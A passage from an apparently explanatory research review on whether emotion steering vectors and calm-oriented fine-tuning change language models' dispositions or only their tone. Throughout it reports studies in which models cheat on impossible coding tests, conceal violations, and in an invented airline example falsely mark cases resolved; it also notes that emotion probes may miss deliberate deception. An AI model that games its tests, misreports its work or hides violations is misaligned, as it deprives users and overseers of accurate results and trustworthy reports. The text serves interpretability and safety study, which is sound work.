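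Peiris objects that the emotion account is hard to falsify, since its defenders can always propose a different emotion for each kind of misbehaviour. Her own account has the same weakness. She attributes relaxed destruction to the agent having a clear path, desperate cheating to its options narrowing, and a cover-up to its managing a known violation. She didn't measure any of these situations separately from the behaviour they're supposed to explain.

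When steered toward desperation, Claude cheated while sounding composed. She argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, more of it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. But people often hide what drives them, and the concept of surface acting depends on this. The result shows that tone may not reveal what drove a choice, which is compatible with either account.

If anything, composed cheating is hard to explain on Peiris's view. If the vector captured only the part of a situation that people describe in emotional words, steering with it should have changed those words most reliably. Instead, steering sometimes changed the model's conduct without changing its tone. Later in her note, she writes that desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, which contradicts both Anthropic's result and her own earlier description of it.

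### The proposed test

Peiris proposes applying both sets of tools to the same episodes. The table gives her main comparisons, with some predictions inferred from her argument.

| Measurement | If emotions drive conduct | If situations drive conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion probes during the cover-ups | Clear readings that match the autoencoder features and last through the concealment | Flat or neutral readings during the concealment |
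| Order of events when tasks fail | Desperation rises before features for reward hacking | Those features become active first, or at the same time |
| Direction of the concealment features | Close to some emotion vectors | Far from all of them |

She also suggests running both tools on wargames. She cites a study in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and asks whether emotion probes would give any warning.

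The first comparison would be worth making, because flat readings during a cover-up would show that monitoring emotions can miss deliberate deception. They wouldn't refute the emotion account in general, since a person can cheat out of desperation and then cover it up calmly. There are also only two episodes, both from early versions of the model.

The order of events is even weaker evidence. In Gross's model of human emotion, a person evaluates a situation and then feels the emotion, so a representation of the situation should come first on either account.

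Both sides could cite the cosine similarity between the feature for unsafe and risky code and its closest emotion vectors. It is 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity only about 0.01 away from 0, so 0.13 reflects a real relationship. But any one of those emotion vectors accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length, since the square of 0.13 is about 0.017.

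No one appears to have published a run of Peiris's test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes emotion probes on interviews about the model's circumstances, but that setting differs from the one in Peiris's test.

The study of contradictory coding tasks by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues comes closest to testing Peiris's idea, though that wasn't its aim. They built their "task going badly" vector from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, and told the models writing the stories not to use emotional words. The vector's reading rose with the number of failed attempts, levelling off at around ten, but not with an irrelevant number in the same sentence. In Qwen3.6-27B, it also rose before the model cheated and fell afterwards, much like the desperation vector in Claude. These results fit the idea that the model represents how its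 task is going.

The researchers then split the vector into a part within the space spanned by 53 emotion vectors and a part at right angles to all of them. The emotional part made up 34 per cent of the vector's squared length, but it had the larger effect when they steered with the two parts at equal strength. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating from 97 to 33 per cent of runs, while subtracting the other part cut it to 70 per cent. Steering with separate vectors for an impossible task and for a hard task that was progressing cut it only to 80 and 77 per cent, respectively.

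This is evidence against the strong version of Peiris's view, that the main cause lies outside the emotional directions. The non-emotional part had some effect and a random direction had none, so emotion vectors probably miss something. But an unrelated vector for nostalgia cut cheating to 83 per cent, so 70 per cent is not a dramatic result.

With moderate steering using the whole vector, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Steering therefore seems to have changed the model's response to the situation more than its understanding of it, although what a model writes about the tests may not capture everything it represents about them.

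Peiris could reply that the 53 emotion vectors partly measure situations, so the "emotional" part also contains information about the situation. Measuring when each part becomes active wouldn't settle this, because the two parts rose together. A randomly chosen cheating run showed a bigger rise than a randomly chosen honest run 80 per cent of the time for the emotional part and 75 per cent of the time for the rest. Only steering with each part separately showed a clear difference between them.

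## Tests that separate a changed disposition from a changed display

The three views predict different results from the same experiments. The table labels them the choice view, the self-description view and the situation view, and lists their predictions for six tests of a model steered with an emotion vector. Supporters haven't spelled out most of these predictions, so many are inferences.

| Test | Choice view | Self-description view | Situation view |
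|---|---|---|---|
| Read later layers with an independent probe | Readings that feed the decision change | Only readings of tone and self-image change | Readings of the situation change, as far as the vector overlaps with them |
| Score a choice that needs no emotional words | The choice moves in a way that fits the emotion | The choice stays the same | A vector for the situation moves the choice more than the emotion vector does |
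| Try unfamiliar situations | The change in choices carries over | Only tone and self-report carry over | The change carries over where the circumstances are similar |
| Remove the emotion direction | Conduct linked to the emotion becomes rarer | The tone changes and the conduct doesn't | Most of the conduct remains |
| Add a contrary instruction | Steering still shifts the odds of each choice | The instruction settles the choice | New facts matter more than instructions about mood |
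| Stop steering | Some effect on choices can outlast the emotional text | Nothing outlasts the text | An assessment of the situation lasts, but not a mood |

### Reading later layers with an independent probe

A researcher who adds a calm vector and then measures calm along the same vector will always find more of it. If v has length 1, adding αv raises the reading along v by exactly α, whether or not the rest of the model responds. Reading at a later layer doesn't avoid this circularity, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Suppose the model processes the same text with and without steering, and a probe with weights r reads a later layer. Then:

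change in reading = α(r · v) + r · (changes in the updates in between)

Only the second term measures how the model responded. If α is 4, r · v is 0.5 and the reading rises by 3, the push accounts for 2 and the model's response for 1. The researcher should also build the probe from different data than the steering vector, such as customer-service transcripts if the vector came from short stories. Otherwise both may pick up the same accidental features of the stories.

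An independent reading can show that something changed, but not that the model uses the change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring later computation to treat the edited value as what it stands for. A model trained to track a changing value met this standard. For example, if someone changed its stored 5 to an 8 and the next step was to add 2, it would get 10. Ordinary steering did worse. Replacing an activation with its naturally occurring counterpart at one layer produced less than 2 per cent of the gain from doing so at all the remaining layers. Steering by a naturally sized amount had about as little effect. Steering that changes the answer may therefore not recreate the state that normally produces it.

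A comparable test for calm would be to steer the model toward calm, have the passenger insult it, and see whether it reacts as an unsteered model does after a calm conversation. No one appears to have published such a test.

The closest comparison of reading a model's internal state with controlling its behavior concerns gambling. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) built a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was still open. The direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts. But steering with it produced a median change of zero in the model's wagers at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered.

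Another check makes it less certain that the model represents the distinction without using it. The model labelled each case as open or settled, and strong steering raised the share it labelled settled only from 14 to 20 per cent. The steering may therefore have been too weak to change even what the model took the situation to be. This check was also imperfect, since some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

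Steering can also make a probe less reliable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under practical assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that reproduces the internal state steering creates. A probe built on ordinary text may therefore give wrong readings, because the steered activations are unlike any in its training data. Steering can also change more than the intended concept. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering for sadness affected how strongly a model believed that a story involved anger. A researcher should therefore measure several emotions and features of the situation together, as Peiris proposed for unsteered episodes.

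### Choices that need no emotional words

In this test, the steered model picks between neutrally labelled options, names a number or acts in a simulated computer system. The researcher records what it does and compares that with what it does when steered in random directions as a control. The best existing examples are Berg and Kaiser's experiment with meaningless zones and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment with edited test files, and both support the choice view.

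Counting the words a model uses is a poor way to measure what it does. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to double-check its maths less often. To measure doubt, he counted paragraphs whose first sentence contained a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". On one problem about an ellipse, the count fell to zero both when he banned such words at the start of paragraphs and when he steered the model. But the model went on checking in Chinese under the ban, and under steering it still made one geometric check without announcing it.

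Numerical answers can also be misleading. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, a wager and a risk rating, but many answers broke this format, including 106 of 216 steered answers in one group of prompts. If a program picks out the first number in each answer, a change in formatting can look like a change in appetite for risk. Leaving out the malformed answers helps, but the remaining answers may not be typical.

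Researchers can avoid this problem by directly measuring the probability the model gives each option. *Under Pressure* (2026) did this for a choice between A and B in which B was a shortcut, though only in a pilot with four prompts. Models sometimes give one letter a higher probability whatever it stands for, so researchers also need to swap the labels.

### Transfer, and how reliable steering is

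To test whether a changed choice carries over to new situations, the researcher fixes the vector, layer and strength using one set of cases, then tests them on cases with different topics, people and answer formats. The researcher should report each situation separately, because an average can hide reversals. If steering raises the rate of a behaviour by 20 points in 70 per cent of situations and lowers it by 20 points in the rest, the average rises by 8 points.

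In 2024, Tan and colleagues steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, towards a range of behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in their tests, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes". Steering also had less effect when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty seemed to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

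Steering methods have improved since then but are still not dependable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) warned that a vector from one dataset may behave differently on another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested a new method on Qwen3-8B over 20-turn conversations, with steering on throughout. The share of replies that were both on topic and fluent fell from 93 to 80 per cent with the new method, and from 52 to 37 per cent with the strongest existing one. The new method's replies were on topic slightly more often by the end, so the decline came from fluency. But a method could do well on this measure while changing only what the model talks about.

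Results also depend on how researchers build the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, gave the strongest vectors on average. Activations from the answers alone gave some of the weakest, even though the answers showed the behaviour. Using activations from calm-sounding replies may therefore be a poor way to build a vector for calm.

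A steering vector's effect also depends on what text researchers subtract to make it. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) turned statements such as "I can't stand jazz music" into vectors and added them in later conversations. When he subtracted the activations for the opposite statement, about being a jazz fan, the vector steered recommendations away from the disliked thing. Subtracting the average for similar complaints about other kinds of music steered recommendations towards it, because this cancelled the dislike and left the topic of jazz. In the same way, subtracting text about other emotions might leave a vector that represents the topic of calm more than the state of being calm.

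The evidence on transfer is mixed. Meek and colleagues' vectors against cheating transferred to new kinds of task, but the own-choice vectors for risk hardly did. A vector may transfer only because both tasks reward the same surface feature, so researchers need to remove such cues from the vector before testing transfer.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a direction can show that it can cause a behaviour. To learn whether the behaviour normally depends on that direction, a researcher has to remove it from the model's activations, using the same projection that took the cues out of the risk vectors. If the direction lies along the first number, removing it turns (3, 4, 5) into (0, 4, 5). Steering with a negative α instead subtracts a fixed amount, which can go past zero and push the model the other way. Subtracting 5, for example, would give (−2, 4, 5). So if subtracting a fixed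 amount of desperation reduces cheating, that doesn't show that the model normally cheats because of desperation.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post written for the forum LessWrong, reports experiments that both added and suppressed directions. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with language models, so the results deserve extra caution. The author told Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that it was a coding assistant on the last of eight attempts at an impossible test and that it would be shut down if it failed. The model could cheat by changing a setting to mark its solution as verified in one scenario, and by copying an answer from a file in another.

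| Steering | Cheated by changing the setting | Cheated by copying the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% |
| Away from "calm and confident" | 4% | 0% |
| Weakly towards "calm and confident" | 31% | 4% |
| Strongly towards "calm and confident" | 44% | 8% |

In the first scenario, cheating ranged from 4 to 44 per cent depending on the direction and strength of steering, a large effect even with only 50 responses per condition. But steering towards calm or confidence made cheating more common, whereas calm made it rarer in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the second scenario, steering in either direction reduced cheating, which suggests that it may just have disturbed the model. Random-direction controls would help to check this. The results show that emotion steering can change a choice, but they don't show a consistent disposition.

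The author then trained probes to predict cheating and related features from the model's responses, and subtracted the probes' directions from every token's activation in new runs. On average, subtracting the cheating direction changed the cheating rate by 0 points according to one AI judge and lowered it by 9 points according to another. Most of that drop came from a single condition.

The suppression experiment suggests that a direction can predict cheating even when the cheating doesn't depend on it. It doesn't show that emotion steering works without the emotion direction, because it suppressed the probe directions and never removed the emotion vector that had changed the cheating rate. Steering and suppression also took place at different layers. Whether the model's ordinary cheating depends on calm or confidence remains untested.

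The counts of cheating are also unreliable. In the suppression experiment, one judge found that the unsteered model cheated in 80 per cent of responses to the first scenario, and the other found cheating in 33 per cent of the same responses. The figure in the steering experiment was 26 per cent. Each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, so the author could have missed a 20-point effect in any one of them.

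The post also gives some support to the situation view. The author built another vector from stories about AI agents that did or didn't have permission to act, and set it at a right angle to the calm vector. In a third scenario, steering one way along this vector reduced cheating from 65 to 20 per cent, and steering the other way raised it to 72 per cent. The vector changed the cheating rate in seven of nine conditions but had no clear effect when the model had to cheat by adding a record to a database. Permission is part of the model's situation, and in this model it affected cheating more consistently than the emotions did.

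Removing a direction may fail to change behaviour because the model can produce the behaviour in another way, or because later layers recompute what the researcher removed. Removal can also change behaviour just by disrupting the model. In the forum study, switching off a feature linked to cheating raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did turning it up.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that it sometimes interrupted itself and tried again while the steering was still on. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction cut the share of responses with a new attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Switching off random features, as a control, didn't reduce it, so self-correction depended partly on those 26 features. A good test for emotion vectors would remove the emotion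 direction from an unsteered model at every layer, and remove random directions as a control.

### When the prompt asks for the opposite

If steering changes a disposition, the change should perhaps survive an instruction to behave differently. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a case in which the effect of steering didn't. They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits from Llama 3.3 70B's activations as it answered questions in the manner of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model ten statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Five of the ten were outgoing, such as "I am the life of the party", and five were reserved.

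Steering along the extraversion vector moved the model's choices from one extreme to the other. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, its answers stayed consistent with that description at every steering strength. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, even without a character description.

This looks like support for the self-description view, but a strong enough prompt could hide a real effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the effects of prompts and steering add up as log-odds. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a probability of 50 per cent corresponds to 0. Their formula is:

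log-odds = a·m + b + g·N^(1−k)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b sets the starting point. The researchers estimate a, b, g and k from the model's answers.

Suppose steering towards introversion lowers the log-odds of an outgoing answer by 2. Without a character description, steering cuts the probability of that answer from 50 to 12 per cent. If a character description raises the log-odds by 6, steering cuts the probability only from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent. Steering has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, but someone counting the model's choices would barely notice it in the second.

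In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from this formula correlated at .98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. But most of the tests measured whether the model would say a particular statement, so they are better evidence about how the model describes itself than about how it acts.

The override may also result from steering only at the last token of the prompt, as Frising and Balcells did. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found that the choice of which tokens to steer changes how strongly steering acts and when the model becomes unstable. The largest usable steering strength was at least ten times as high at the last prompt token as across all the prompt tokens.

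Steering sometimes overrides an explicit instruction. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, steered three models towards particular programming languages and software libraries while the prompt asked for the alternative. The vector, added at every token, often competed with or overrode the instruction, more reliably for common choices, such as Python, than for rare ones. Choosing a library is not an emotional display, so steering can clearly change some choices against the prompt. But these vectors targeted the choice itself, and emotion vectors might be weaker.

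The Big Five override is therefore weak evidence that steering is shallow. Even a clerk who feels real sympathy may charge the fee if her manager orders her to. A better test would strengthen the contrary instruction step by step and record when the model's choice flips. If steering changes how strong the instruction must be to flip the choice, then the instruction overrode steering only because it was stronger. Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of examples in the prompt. The self-description view would gain support if steering changed the model's tone but never the point where its choices flipped.

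An instruction can also counteract steering without mentioning the trait. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off topic, the share of responses it corrected rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

### After the steering stops

When a researcher stops adding a vector, its effect can continue through the text the model wrote under steering or through the activations stored in the KV cache. Berg and Kaiser's two versions of the zone experiment show how to separate these routes.

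In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu steered four models for only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response, across tasks that covered safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of maths answers. In one case, the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused a drug-synthesis request without further steering. Brief steering also affected how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of mathematical reasoning.

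Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether a changed internal state persists or the effect continues because of the text already written. The text is an obvious possible cause of the continued refusal, since a model that has just written "Sorry" is likely to go on refusing. An effect that persists this way is compatible with the self-description view, because changing the first few displayed words could be enough to produce it.

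Vitenko tested the stored activations more directly. He took 789 answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written under steering and ran each one, unchanged, through the model with and without steering. Steering acted only at paragraph breaks, and it typically made the token right after a break 793 times as likely. It could affect the other tokens only through the stored activations. For those tokens, the median ratio of the probability with steering to the probability without it was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

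The stored activations therefore had very little effect in this experiment, but they clearly affected the later choice in Berg and Kaiser's. The two results may be compatible. Vitenko's vector was meant to shorten reasoning, not to change an emotion. He steered a small share of tokens and averaged over whole maths solutions, in which few tokens involve a real choice. Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages and then asked about what those passages described. A small average effect on later tokens doesn't rule out a larger one on a few important decisions.

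When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with only 2 to 3 per cent for a steered model. Much of the self-correction seems to come from reading the text alone, while the steering interferes. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes a related problem with prompts, in which earlier context still affects the output after the guidance changes mid-conversation.

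A changed disposition could last only as long as the steering, so an effect doesn't have to persist to count as one. If an effect persists with the words held fixed, researchers still have to find out whether it is tied to one subject, as it seemed to be in the zone experiment. They could look for something more like a mood by steering the model during one task and then giving it an unrelated one.

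### An invented example: one calm vector in all six tests

The numbers in this example are invented. When an airline's rebooking model can't find a passenger a seat, it is supposed to say so, but it sometimes falsely marks the passenger as rebooked and closes the case. A researcher builds a calm vector from short stories and runs 1,000 cases in each condition. Steering with random vectors of the same size leaves the rate of false closures between 38 and 42 per cent.

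| Test | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reading | Reads later layers with probes for agitation and for a failing task, built from transcripts, and subtracts the direct effect of the push | Agitation falls by 1.1 standard deviations and task failure by 0.1. Random directions move each by up to 0.2 |
| Choice | Counts false closures in the system's records | They fall from 40% to 22% |
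| Transfer | Tries a hotel desk, then a stock-taking task with no customers | False entries fall from 35% to 21% at the hotel and from 30% to 29% in stock-taking |
| Removal | Removes the calm direction from the unsteered model | False closures go from 40% to 38% |
| Contrary instruction | Tells the model to close every case by six o'clock, whatever it takes | False closures are 90% without steering and 80% with it |
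| Persistence | Stops steering before the next case | The rate is 28%. It is 29% if the model reprocesses the same text without steering, and 39% if she steered it only while it read neutral text |

The first two results count against the self-description view in this job. The model makes fewer false closures, according to system records that don't depend on its tone, and a probe built from other data detects less agitation. The reading for task failure barely changes, so steering doesn't seem to have made the model think the search is going better. That counts against the simplest version of the situation view, although the probe could have missed some other feature of the situation.

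In the transfer test, the vector reduces false entries at the airline and the hotel but not in stock-taking, which makes a general disposition unlikely. The vector may work only when the model is dealing with a customer, which would again fit the situation view.

When the researcher removes the calm direction, the rate of false closures changes no more than chance would explain. Adding calm can prevent false closures, but she has no evidence that a lack of calm causes them. The model may also have other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

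The vector seems to act about as strongly under the contrary instruction as before, even though the steered model still makes false closures in 80 per cent of cases. The fall from 40 to 22 per cent lowers the log-odds by 0.86, and the same change starting from 90 per cent would give 79 per cent, which is close to 80. The instruction therefore looks like a stronger cause that pushes the other way.

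Most of the effect that persists after steering stops comes from the text the model wrote while steered. When the model reprocesses that text without steering, the rate of the measured behavior hardly changes. Steering the model while it reads neutral text has almost no later effect, so these tests show no sign of a lasting mood.

The results suggest that the vector changes how the model acts with customers, mainly while the steering is on. She could add an impatient manager to the stock-taking task. If the vector then reduced false entries, it would seem to affect how the model responds to pressure from people in general. If it didn't, she would have to look for something else that the airline and hotel jobs share and the stock-taking task lacks.

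## Whether training a calm manner changes the state behind it

A steering vector acts only while someone adds it, apart from the traces it leaves in the text and the KV cache. Developers who want a lasting change fine-tune the model instead, and they usually reward it only for what it writes. The model therefore gets the same reward whether training changes its internal state or only makes its writing calmer. Similarly, an airline that paid its clerks a bonus for every smile would pay the same for surface acting, where a clerk only displays the feeling, as for deep acting, where the clerk tries to feel it.

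Most of the evidence concerns Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that writes increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps telling it that it's wrong.

### Gemma under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer for several turns. Some tasks were easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and others were impossible puzzles. In one puzzle, they asked the model to make exactly 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without reaching 150 along the way, and falsely told it that a solution existed.

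Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, strong distress 5 or 6, and a complete breakdown 9 or 10. By the eighth turn, more than 70 per cent of Gemma's conversations had reached 5 or above, compared with less than 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One of Gemma's replies included "I give up. Seriously." and ended in garbled text and crying emojis.

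Failing at the puzzle wasn't enough to raise Gemma's distress scores, which stayed flat at about 1.7 when the user just said "Okay" or "Continue". When Soligo and colleagues replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note that the response had been omitted, only about 14 per cent of its replies to the puzzles scored 5 or above by the fifth turn, against about 80 per cent with the full history. This means that much of the distress builds up through text Gemma has already written. A model trained not to write the first distressed sentence might therefore stay calm for the rest of the conversation, even if nothing else about it had changed.

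### Training on 280 pairs of answers

Reassurance in the prompt helped only partly. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible was also a win, cut its average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or above. Soligo and colleagues kept the calmest of these replies, stripped out the reassurance, and paired 280 of them with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. They then trained Gemma on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

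loss = −log σ(β × (c − f))

Here c is how much training has raised the log-probability of the calm answer, and f is the same for the frustrated answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. Before training, c and f are both 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises c to 10 and lowers f to −20, σ(3) is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The formula doesn't include the model's activations, so any internal change that makes the calm answer more likely relative to the frustrated one lowers the loss.

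Across all the rejection tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or above fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Although Gemma had trained only on number puzzles, it also became calmer on ordinary questions and in open-ended conversations where another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Its scores on maths, science and emotional-intelligence tests didn't drop, so it hadn't simply learned to abandon hard problems.

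Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers without showing it bad ones, failed to make Gemma calmer. One set of calm answers made it slightly more distressed. Soligo and colleagues suspect that this training made the replies longer, which left more room for emotion. The training answers also weren't entirely calm. One that the judge scored 0 included "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

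In a harder test, Soligo and colleagues took replies that had already scored 7 or more, paraphrased them, cut them off near the end and had the trained model continue them. In 38 per cent of cases, the continuation still scored 5 or above. That rate was lower than the original Gemma's and about the same as that of the base model, which had been trained only to predict text. Training had mostly stopped Gemma from starting to spiral, but it had not taught the model to recover once a spiral was under way.

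### What changed in the middle layers

Soligo and colleagues saw the risk that they had trained away only the expression, and they looked for evidence in two places.

The researchers trained Gemma by attaching small sets of extra weights, called adapters, so they could choose which of its 62 layers to change. They reasoned that if DPO had only taught Gemma to hold back emotional words, changing the last layers should be enough. But training from layer 40 onwards did little, while training layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training every layer.

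This rules out a simple filter at the end of the model, but it's weaker evidence about deeper changes, because a model also has to determine its tone before the last few layers. Claude's activations already represent the emotion of the coming text about two-thirds of the way through the model. Layers 30 to 35 are about halfway through Gemma, so changing them could affect how the next reply sounds without affecting which actions Gemma would take.

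For the second piece of evidence, they read emotion off the activations directly. They sorted about 1,200 words in Gemma's vocabulary into anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness. At each layer they converted the activation into word scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer, and calculated:

reading for sadness = average over sadness words of (score now − usual score) ÷ usual spread

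They also subtracted the part of each reading that rose and fell with random words. Both models then processed the same frustrated conversations, written by the original Gemma. In one long conversation, the original model's anger reading averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal at the end of the first turn, and sadness later took over. In the trained model, no negative emotion averaged more than 0.2. Across 12 conversations, the readings peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one. The original model's readings were already high 20 to 40 tokens before it first expressed an emotion.

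Keeping the text the same was a good choice, since the difference can't come from the trained model reading calmer words. But the reading measures how strongly the activation favours emotional words, and DPO had just trained the model to make those words less likely. A Gemma that had learned only to avoid such words would probably get a low reading too. A probe built from separate material is meant to avoid this circularity. Soligo and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that a hidden emotion is hard to detect when it can only be checked against the sentiment of the text.

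The low readings are also hard to reconcile with the failed recoveries. If distressed text no longer produced much of an internal response in the trained model, we would expect the model to calm down more often when continuing that text.

There is good evidence that DPO changed more than the last step of Gemma's writing, but little evidence that it changed a state that would drive other choices. Soligo and colleagues didn't steer with their emotion readings or give the trained model a chance to cheat. They reasonably point out that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns make strategic concealment unlikely, but training can separate a model's words from its other behaviour even if the model has no strategy.

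### Calm histories and a deletion command

Shah and Africa (2026), in *Gemma Gets Help*, added a test that came closer to measuring a choice. They extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma it could type a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated. Gemma typed the command in 49 per cent of conversations about maths puzzles and 36 per cent of those that began with everyday prompts. When the user accepted its answers instead, the rate was close to zero.

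Before training anything, Shah and Africa tried to calm conversations that had become heated by the fifth or tenth turn. They rewrote all of Gemma's earlier replies to sound calm, keeping the factual content, but frustration was back at 5 or above within five to seven more turns. Rewriting the replies as cheerful self-talk worked no better, and Gemma's next replies sometimes included questions about why it was being told it was wrong if it had been calm all along. Shah and Africa conclude that the model produces frustration afresh whenever a user keeps rejecting its answers, rather than carrying it over from the conversation history.

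That would fit the situation view, but the result has a more ordinary explanation. In the first study, Gemma's average score took eight turns to rise from 1.5 to 5.5 in a fresh conversation. A rebound in five to seven turns isn't much faster, so the rewrite may have worked as a reset, after which new distressed replies accumulated as before. Soligo and colleagues got a longer-lasting effect by hiding Gemma's replies at every turn. However, the rebound was faster after more thorough rewrites, which favours Shah and Africa's reading.

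Encouragement also gave a confusing result. When the user said "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still rejecting the answer, Gemma deleted itself about a quarter as often on the maths puzzles. But among the conversations that reached turn 20, frustration was higher than under neutral rejection. Shah and Africa compare this to a pressure cooker, in which the positive tone hides frustration that later bursts out. The difference could also arise because many of the most frustrated conversations under neutral rejection had already ended in self-deletion, which would lower the average for the rest.

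Shah and Africa then used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a difficult prompt as it would to a clean one. They collected 1,868 conversations in which Gemma gave a frustrated reply, scored 5 or above. They left the rejections in each conversation but replaced the frustrated reply with a calm one, usually the answer Gemma gave when asked the question once with no rejections. They mixed these conversations with ordinary instruction-following examples and trained Gemma on them for a single pass.

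| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deletion on maths puzzles | 49% | 0% |
| Self-deletion on everyday prompts | 36% | 1.6% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 49% | 87% |
| Resistance to misleading hints in multiple-choice questions | 65% | 70.75% |
| Biased answers on a separate sycophancy test (lower is better) | 30.9% | 32.4% |

Average frustration over the 20 turns fell by 86 per cent. Training on the instruction-following examples alone reduced frustration somewhat but didn't stop Gemma from using the deletion command, so the calm replies account for much of the change.

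Since this is a form of supervised fine-tuning, it's a little surprising that it worked where the earlier attempt had failed. The source of the calm answers may explain the difference. Soligo and colleagues took theirs from conversations in which a reassured Gemma was still being told it was wrong, so many of the answers contained apologies. Most of Shah and Africa's came from conversations in which the model had nothing to apologise for.

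The drop in self-deletion is not fully independent of tone, because the prompt offered deletion as an option for when the model was too frustrated. Typing the command was partly a way for the model to say it was frustrated, so a model that had stopped describing itself that way would have little reason to use it. A better test would offer a choice that no one had linked to an emotion, such as faking a solution to the puzzle.

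Training may also have taught Gemma to discount what users say about its answers. In one reply, after 13 rejections, the trained model calmly worked through a puzzle about the price of a bat and ball, barely acknowledging that anyone had objected. Its answer was right, so ignoring the user did no harm. But if it has learned to discount objections, it might look just as composed when the user has found a real mistake.

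### Does transfer show that the change is deep?

After consistency training, Gemma refused nearly nine in ten dangerous requests, up from about half, even though none of the training examples involved such requests. Shah and Africa think that frustration, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests all happen when pressure from the conversation pushes the model away from its usual assistant character. Training it to keep that character under one kind of pressure would then help with the others. If they are right, consistency training changed a disposition.

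The sycophancy results fit this less well. A model that holds firm under pressure should resist users' opinions more reliably, but Gemma improved on only one of the two tests. On the other, where questions came with a distracting argument, biased answers rose by 14.4 points. Shah and Africa suggest that calm training may have taught the model to engage with other points of view when it should have pushed back. In another test, they put facts about someone like Hitler or Ted Bundy before the question to see whether Gemma would take on that person's character. The score rose from 52.5 to 60.7, but it is unclear whether Gemma improved, because they say in one place that higher scores are better and in another that lower scores are.

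Even the refusals might come from a shallow change in how Gemma begins its replies. In the valence–arousal study, steering Llama towards less intense emotion made it refuse more often, possibly because it became more likely to start with words such as "I can't". Training Gemma on flat replies could have had a similar effect. The transfer tests also didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether Gemma's judgement improved or it just became warier in general. Its results on broad knowledge and conversation tests did hold up.

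Transfer shows that the model learned more than a set of replies. It is stronger evidence of a changed disposition when the new behaviour shares little wording with the training examples and follows from the supposed disposition. Calmer answers to history questions after training on number puzzles meet the first condition only weakly, because the model displays the same calm in both. The change in refusals meets it better, but it would be more convincing if sycophancy had also changed.

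### The next Gemma

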